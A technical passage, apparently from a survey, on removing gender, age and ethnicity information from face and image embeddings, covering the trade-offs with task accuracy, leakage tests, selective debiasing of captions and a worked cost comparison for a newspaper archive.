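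The version of TEMPER with 128 numbers made false match rates fairer but left ethnicity predictable. Before the removal, false matches on IJB-C were about five times as common among Asian people as among people labelled Caucasian. Afterwards, they were 1.6 times as common, and the true match rate was still 95.0%. But attackers trained on RFW could predict ethnicity from this version with 53.4% balanced accuracy, so it would be a poor choice for protecting stored embeddings.

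| Misleading sign of success | Test that exposes it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier used in training only guesses | Train a new probe on the frozen embeddings | 51.8% or less in training, at least 62.2% for a new network |
| A linear probe only guesses | Add a neural network and a nearest-neighbour vote | 48.0% for the linear probe after LEACE, 96.0% for the network |
| A probe gives everyone the same label | Standardise the numbers and weight the groups equally | 50.0% before these changes, 70.4% after |
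| Every bias score along the old direction is zero | Test the nearest neighbours and train a new probe | Correlation with original word bias still 0.686 |
| k-means clusters or a t-SNE plot mix the groups | Train probes on the full edited embeddings | Brightness can hide gender from k-means but not from a linear probe |
| Leakage is at chance | Measure the task on the same embeddings | Similarity of 0.995 for the same person and for strangers |
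| Leakage falls as the embedding gets shorter | Compare with principal components or random numbers | 58.4% leakage with 22 components and no labels |
| Attackers from another dataset fail | Train attackers on the test collection, using different people | Ethnicity leakage up from 36.2% to 53.4% |
| A template looks like noise | Train a capable model on the templates | Gender accuracy of at least 89.4% |
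| False match rates are equal | Compare false non-matches for each group | 7.8% for women, 4.5% for men |
| The outcome gap shrinks with the old classifier | Retrain the classifier on the edited embeddings | Gap of 0.084 before retraining, 0.158 after |

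## When the attribute and the task use the same visual evidence

Removing an attribute usually lowers accuracy somewhat, as it did in emotion recognition and face verification. Better methods can reduce this loss but can't always eliminate it, because the task needs some of the same visual evidence that reveals a person's gender or age. The size of the unavoidable loss depends on how the evidence for the attribute overlaps with the evidence for the task.

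### Recognising a person reveals their gender

The entropy argument of Öztürk and colleagues, by which an embedding that identifies a person also reveals their gender, can be extended to give the minimum cost of removal. With R for the embedding, Y for the identity and C for the gender as before, anyone who is uncertain about C must be at least as uncertain about Y:

H(C | R) ≤ H(Y | R)

If the embedding hides gender completely, H(C | R) equals H(C), which is ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats with equal numbers of men and women. At least 0.69 nats of uncertainty about identity must then remain.

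An embedding can hide gender completely and still distinguish almost everyone. Suppose a database contains 500 men and 500 women, and we pair each man with a woman and give each pair its own shared embedding. Each embedding narrows the 1,000 people down to one man and one woman, so it reveals nothing about gender. Verification would accept every true match and would wrongly accept only 1 in 999 comparisons between different people.

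No encoder could do this for strangers, because the pairing needs a list of everyone in advance. Still, the logical limit alone can't explain why TEMPER rejected 17.6% of matching pairs at a similar false match rate. Most of that loss probably occurred because features that distinguish one man from another, such as a beard or the shape of the jaw, also help to distinguish men from women.

Age is different because the same person can appear at many ages, so knowing who someone is doesn't settle how old they are in a particular picture. Georgopoulos and colleagues tested both attributes on KANFace, their collection of public figures photographed years apart. They split each embedding z into a part for recognition and one part for each protected attribute:

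z ≈ A B z + D₁ T₁ B z + D₂ T₂ B z, with AᵀD₁ = AᵀD₂ = 0

The matrix B compresses the embedding. The matrix A turns the result into the recognition part, while D and T turn it into the age and gender parts. The conditions on the right make the attribute parts perpendicular to the recognition part. Training also includes classifiers for age and gender, and adjusts the other matrices to make the classifiers' predictions as uncertain as possible.

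This method partly separated out age. Faces of people under 18 clustered much less afterwards, and recognition improved for people under 18 and over 60. The original network had recognised only 40% of the pictures of girls and 45% of those of boys, compared with more than 80% for people aged 46 to 60. Gender remained clearly visible in the embeddings, and the method could not separate it without lowering recognition accuracy. Both findings rest partly on t-SNE plots, which can mislead, but the contrast between age and gender is what one would expect from the identity argument.

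Removal can also fail because the picture lacks the information the task needs. The same method did not adequately reduce the gender gap in age estimation, where errors were larger for women. Georgopoulos and colleagues suggest that makeup and cosmetic surgery make the age of female celebrities harder to see. If that is right, no change to the embeddings can close the gap. Removing age from a gender classifier worked better. It improved accuracy for boys, which had been only 53%, compared with 92% for girls.

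### When the correct answers differ between groups

Suppose 70% of the men and 20% of the women in a photo collection wear neckties, and a classifier has to find the neckties. As in the surgeon example, embeddings without gender information force the classifier to label the same share p of men and women. Within each group, its error rate is at least the difference between p and the true share:

| Share labelled "necktie" | Lowest error rate, men | Lowest error rate, women | Sum |
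|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 45% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 20% | 50% | 0% | 50% |

In *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, Zhao and Gordon (2019; journal version 2022) prove that whenever a classifier's predictions are independent of the group, the two groups' error rates add up to at least the difference between their base rates (the share of each group for which the correct answer is yes). Here the difference is 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50, so at least one group has an error rate of 25% or more.

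Partial removal weakens the limit. If the shares of men and women who receive the label may differ by 0.30, the error rates must add up to at least 0.20. Leakage limits how much the shares can differ. If the best possible probe has a balanced accuracy of 60%, they can differ by at most 2 × 0.60 − 1 = 0.20, and the error rates must add up to at least 0.30. The best probe found in a test doesn't guarantee this, because a better one may exist.

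The theorem sets no limit when the base rates are equal, so hiding gender need not hurt a task whose correct answers are equally common among men and women. It also doesn't rule out equal error rates when the base rates differ. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) points out that a perfect classifier has equal error rates even then.

The theorem also doesn't directly limit a classifier trained after LEACE, because the classifier can give a label to different shares of men and women even when their average embeddings are equal.

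Overall accuracy can hide a high error rate in a small group. If only 10% of the people in the collection are women, a classifier that assigns a label to 70% of each group can be right about every man and wrong about half of the women, and its overall error rate would be just 5%.

Zhao and Gordon tested the trade-off on US census records, using a critic to remove gender from a network that predicts whether someone earns at least $50,000 a year. The base rates were 31.0% for men and 11.3% for women, a difference of 0.197. The last column gives the minimum that the theorem allows for each parity gap:

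| Weight of the critic | Parity gap | Sum of error rates | Difference in error rates | Minimum sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 0.189 | 0.275 | 0.115 | 0.008 |
| 1 | 0.113 | 0.286 | 0.106 | 0.084 |
| 5 | 0.032 | 0.295 | 0.106 | 0.165 |
| 50 | 0.028 | 0.360 | 0.112 | 0.169 |

With a weight of 5, the parity gap nearly disappeared, while the sum of the error rates rose by only 0.020. Increasing the weight to 50 added another 0.065 to the sum but hardly changed the parity gap. The theorem did not require this increase, because the errors were already well above the minimum. The difference in error rates hardly changed either, although Zhao and Gordon describe it as gradually decreasing.

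### Gender cues throughout the picture

The theorem applies to one task label at a time, but a photograph contains many things that are more common with one gender. Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, looked for such cues in COCO and OpenImages, another large collection of everyday photographs. They hid or simplified parts of each picture and trained new classifiers to predict the person's perceived gender from what was left:

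| What the classifier received | AUROC, COCO | AUROC, OpenImages |
|---|---|---|
| The whole picture | 93.4% | 81.2% |
| The person on a black background | 92.7% | |
| Only the person's silhouette | 74.8% | |
| The positions of 17 body points | 64.8% | |
| The same points, centred and scaled to one size | 58.0% | |
| A white rectangle in place of the person, on black | 58.0% | 62.2% |
| The scene with a rectangle covering the person | 70.8% | 63.1% |
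| A list of the objects in the scene | 75.4% | 63.3% |
| The picture reduced to 7 × 7 pixels | 59.2% | 63.9% |
| The average red, green and blue values | 58.0% | 59.1% |

Guessing would give 50%, so three numbers for the average colour of a whole photograph were enough to do better than chance. Meister and colleagues think this is because many pictures of men show grassy sports fields, while many pictures of women are close-ups. On average, women filled 18% of a COCO picture and men 13%. The poses that the classifier labelled male tended to be small and active, and those it labelled female tended to be large and still. Position alone revealed very little, with an AUROC of 51.5% for the centre of the person's rectangle.

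Objects are the most difficult cue because the task may be to recognise them. In COCO, skateboards and neckties were associated with men, and handbags and hair dryers with women. COCO's 80 object labels alone predict gender with an AUROC of 75.4%, so any embedding from which a classifier can read all of them correctly must allow gender prediction at least that accurate. The same argument applies to identity. Dropping a few stereotyped objects wouldn't solve the problem, because even 30 randomly chosen objects gave an AUROC of 66.8%.

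To see what a removal method deletes, Meister and colleagues trained the network that masks parts of a picture to keep a critic from predicting gender. On average, it masked about a fifth of the background, and 76.8% of the pixels it removed were in the background. They conclude that removing gender from such datasets is largely infeasible, because it also deletes objects and scenery that the task may need.

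The 76.8% is less bad than it seems, because most of a photograph is background. If people fill about 15% of a picture, these figures imply that the network masked roughly a third of the person and a fifth of the background, so it still targeted people more than their surroundings. Partial removal can also be worthwhile, as the COCO results with the late-layer critic showed. Meister and colleagues' argument is strongest against complete removal, and they acknowledge that a gender cue in a dataset need not affect a particular task or harm anyone.

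Such cues also complicate measurement. In *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025) found them in four image collections used to test models for gender bias, including FACET. With equal numbers of men and women, a classifier predicted gender from the list of objects in each image with 71% to 81% accuracy. They then changed details unrelated to the person and remeasured several models' bias. Covering 10% of the objects changed the bias score of one version of CLIP by 16.6% on average. A slight blur of the background changed the bias score of LLaVA-OneVision, a model that answers questions about images, by 166% in one collection.

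Hirota and colleagues argue that current tests often measure a model's reaction to the background rather than to gender. But if a model rates women as less suited to a job because more of them appear in kitchens, the women in those pictures still get a worse result. The score correctly measures a difference between groups but doesn't identify its cause. Subtracting a gender direction may not change how the model reacts to kitchens. Hirota and colleagues recommend reporting how much a bias score changes when the background is edited, which helps to find the cause.

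### Several attributes that overlap

Removing two attributes can be harder than removing either alone. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues, 2026) studied this with UrbanCars, a set of artificial pictures of cars rather than people. The task is to distinguish city cars from country cars. In the training pictures, most city cars appear with a city background and a city object, such as a fire hydrant, while most country cars appear with a rural background and a rural object, such as a cow. The hardest test pictures reverse both patterns, for instance by placing a city car on a farm road next to a cow.

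They trained a linear classifier on CLIP embeddings, with and without removal. In the removal method PRISM, a language model proposes attributes that might mislead the classifier, and a projection learned from written scene descriptions suppresses them. A simpler version, PRISM-mini, projects out the attributes' text directions without training:

| Method | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
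|---|---|---|
| No removal | 81.18% | 38.71% |
| PRISM, attributes proposed by a language model | 61.49% | 3.23% |
| PRISM, true attributes named | 67.94% | 17.74% |
| PRISM-mini, attributes proposed by a language model | 73.79% | 11.29% |
| PRISM-mini, true attributes named | 76.61% | 20.97% |
| Separating similar cars of different classes | 90.59% | 81.18% |

Naming the true attributes helped, but removal still did worse than leaving the embeddings unchanged. Mertia and colleagues found that the text directions for background and object had a cosine of 0.58. Subtracting one would leave √(1 − 0.58²) = 81% of the other's length. They suggest that the classifier then relies more heavily on what remains.

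This can't be the whole explanation, because projecting out both directions together removes both completely. Loss of task content seems at least as likely an explanation. The text embeddings of a city street and a city car probably have much in common, so removing the street direction may also remove part of the car's. The drop in overall accuracy supports this, and Mertia and colleagues also mention the possibility.

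The last row is their own method, which works without named attributes. It finds pairs of training pictures with different class labels but unusually similar embeddings. In UrbanCars, 94.8% of these pairs had the same kind of background or object, compared with 18.1% of all pairs from different classes. The method then learns a linear map that pushes these pairs apart and pulls dissimilar pictures of the same class together. This strengthens the evidence for the class instead of erasing everything else.

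The result doesn't apply to every task involving people. A car looks the same on a farm road as in a city, so the class and the background are separable in principle. A person's age and gender are less separable because both change the appearance of the same face.

Removal had mixed results on faces. Mertia and colleagues also used BFFHQ, in which a classifier has to distinguish young from old people although age and gender are strongly linked in the training pictures. The table gives accuracy on the worst group, in percent, for different shares of training faces that break this link:

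| Faces that break the link | No removal | PRISM | PRISM-mini | Separating similar faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 78.00 | 83.20 | 57.20 | 84.00 |
| 1% | 82.80 | 84.80 | 72.80 | 86.67 |
| 2% | 87.60 | 89.60 | 79.60 | 90.67 |
| 5% | 92.00 | 92.80 | 88.80 | 95.87 |

PRISM helped at every level, most of all when only 0.5% of the faces broke the link. PRISM-mini did worse than no removal every time. Since age and gender directions overlap in CLIP embeddings, projecting out the gender direction may well have removed age information too. Increasing the share of faces that break the link from 0.5% to 5% raised accuracy without any removal from 78% to 92%, more than any of the methods achieved at 0.5%. For someone who can still choose the training pictures, adding such faces may work better than removing gender from the embeddings.

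Neither test included LEACE or the difference of means from labelled pictures, so the failures of PRISM and PRISM-mini are evidence only against removal methods that take their directions from text.

### Editing only the unclear pictures

When a task needs gender information for only some images, we can remove it from the others. Lin and colleagues do this for image captioning with BioPro. If a photograph shows someone from behind and their gender is unclear, the caption should use a word such as "person", but it may include gender when that is clearly visible.

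BioPro estimates a gender subspace from pairs of synthetic pictures, as described earlier, using the embeddings inside LLaVA, a model that writes captions. A picture's score is the length of its projection onto the first gender direction. Pictures in which gender is clear tend to score higher, so BioPro removes the gender subspace from the embeddings of pictures that score below a threshold δ and leaves the others unchanged.

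To choose δ, Lin and colleagues fit one curve to the scores of unclear pictures and another to those of clear pictures in a labelled validation set. They then maximise

share of unclear pictures below δ + λ × share of clear pictures above δ

Suppose a low threshold edits 60% of the unclear pictures and preserves 95% of the clear ones, while a high threshold edits 85% and preserves 75%. With λ = 1, the totals are 1.55 and 1.60, which favors the high threshold. With λ = 3, they are 3.45 and 3.10, which favors the low one. A larger λ should therefore preserve more of the clear pictures. But in the published experiments, raising λ from 2 to 4 made gender words rarer in both groups. The software may apply λ differently from the formula, so users should check both groups directly.

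The next table gives the percentage of captions that contain a gender word such as "man" or "woman", for two versions of LLaVA:

| Method | LLaVA-1.5, unclear | LLaVA-1.5, clear | LLaVA-NeXT, unclear | LLaVA-NeXT, clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 36.2 | 80.3 | 15.9 | 72.6 |
| BioPro | 23.0 | 68.7 | 12.3 | 64.1 |
| BioPro without a threshold | 20.3 | 61.9 | 11.3 | 55.5 |
| Written instruction not to guess | 16.3 | 54.9 | 7.1 | 38.7 |

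Ideally, the values would fall to zero for unclear pictures and stay the same for clear ones. The threshold helps, since BioPro without it lost many more gender words in clear pictures. Lin and colleagues combine both goals in one score, and BioPro did best on it for both models. Two automatic measures of caption quality hardly changed.

But the selection is far from precise. With LLaVA-1.5, the use of gender words fell by 13 points for unclear pictures and by almost 12 points for clear ones, probably because stereotypes also raise the score. If the model strongly associates skateboards with men, a skateboarder seen from behind may score above the threshold, and BioPro will leave the embedding unchanged. This would make the most biased unclear pictures the least likely to be edited.

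Removing gender selectively is easier with text because the words usually show whether gender matters. *SANER* (Hirota, Chen and colleagues, 2024) criticises projection methods for erasing gender even from "a female doctor". With one such method, an image generator given that prompt produced pictures of men. *SANER* instead trains a small layer on gender-neutral sentences. The layer adjusts the CLIP embedding of "a person is eating salad" so that it is equally similar to the embeddings of the same sentence with "a woman" and "a man". A second loss keeps the embeddings of the original captions, including those that mention gender, close to their old values.

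On FairFace, SANER reduced the gender MaxSkew of occupation searches from 0.337 to 0.145, while projecting out the gender prompts raised it to 0.374. SANER requires only lists of gendered words, not gender labels for the images.

Image generation adds a further difficulty because a generated person usually looks male or female even if the prompt doesn't specify a gender. When Lin and colleagues applied only the projection to the image generator FLUX.1-dev, the more common gender's share of the pictures for an average occupation fell from 93.2% to 92.1%. BioPro therefore also shifts the embeddings towards the rarer gender, which lowered the share to 67.8%. Prompts that specified a gender produced the wrong one in only 0.2% of cases.

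### Blindness or awareness

Methods such as BioPro assume that a fair system should recognise gender differences where they matter and ignore them elsewhere. Not everyone accepts this view, and some hold instead that a fair system should be blind to gender and treat everyone the same.

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) argue for the second position in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, using language models. For example, the US military draft applies to men but not to women, so a model that gives the same answer for both is wrong. They wrote eight sets of questions, half of which require different answers for different groups. Their DiffAware measure is the share of these questions for which the model picks the right group. Their CtxtAware measure is the share of correct choices among cases in which the model either distinguished the groups correctly or distinguished them when it shouldn't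 have.

For example, a model might pick the right group in 600 of 1,000 questions that call for a distinction, and wrongly pick a group in 200 of 1,000 that don't. Its DiffAware score is 600 / 1,000 = 0.60, and its CtxtAware score is 600 / (600 + 200) = 0.75.

Two models from 2024 scored almost perfectly on older fairness tests but rarely above 0.75 on these measures. Instructions to avoid bias usually lowered DiffAware. After such an instruction, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation might answer that neither gender was. When instructed to pay more attention to differences, the models also distinguished groups when they shouldn't have.

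The case for blindness is partly practical. Blindness is easy to test by changing the group and seeing whether the answer changes. It also doesn't require anyone to decide which differences are legitimate, and Wang, Phan and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong decision leads to unfair discrimination and makes group differences look fixed. With images, blindness also helps protect privacy, because a system has to record or guess a person's gender to take it into account.

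That last point creates a problem for Meister and colleagues' advice. They recommend methods that take gender into account, such as a separate classifier for each gender, but choosing the right classifier requires knowing each person's gender, and they also warn against predicting gender automatically. Their other recommendation, measuring errors separately for each group, is easier to follow because only the test pictures need labels.

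*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026), a later study, suggests that the two positions are easier to combine than they seem. It argues that language models have often learned the relevant differences but default to equal treatment when they have to identify a difference and judge its importance at once. Asking for the two steps separately improved results with ten models on four sets of questions. Captioning can follow the same order, first establishing whether gender is visible and then deciding whether to mention it.

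Neither position settles how to handle an embedding that serves many tasks. The gender information that a search for "mother" needs may bias a search for "doctor". Unless the goal is privacy, it makes more sense to keep the original embeddings and edit a copy for each task, because a projection can't be undone.

### A decision for photo captions

Suppose a newspaper uses LLaVA-1.5 to write captions for its photo archive, so that blind readers know what the pictures show. If the photographer recorded who is in a picture and which pronouns they use, the caption should use that record. For the remaining pictures, the editors want gender words where the gender is clear, but no guesses.

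They have to weigh the guesses they would avoid against the useful words they would lose. Lin and colleagues had 3,410 unclear and 10,780 clear pictures and used half of each for testing. Applying their percentages to 1,705 unclear and 5,390 clear pictures gives these estimates:

| Choice | Guesses avoided | Useful gender words lost |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the captions alone | 0 | 0 |
| BioPro | 225 | 621 |
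| Written instruction not to guess | 339 | 1,366 |
| Replace every gender word with a neutral one | 618 | 4,327 |

BioPro loses about 2.8 useful words for each guess it avoids. Switching from BioPro to the written instruction loses about 6.5 words for each additional guess avoided, and switching from the instruction to replacing every word loses about 10.6. BioPro is the best choice if the editors consider one guess as bad as five missing words, but leaving the captions unchanged is better if they consider it only as bad as two.

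Before deciding, they should label a few hundred of their own pictures and repeat the calculation. They should also count how often a caption gives the wrong gender for someone whose gender is clear, because the percentages above don't distinguish correct gender words from wrong ones.

The best choice can depend on the mix of pictures. The test set had about three clear pictures for every unclear one. If the archive has equal numbers of both, perhaps because it contains many crowd scenes, and the percentages stay the same, BioPro loses only 0.9 words for each guess it avoids. Compared with the written instruction, replacing every gender word then loses 3.4 words for each additional guess avoided. Editors who consider a guess as bad as five missing words should then replace every gender word, which requires no change to the embeddings.
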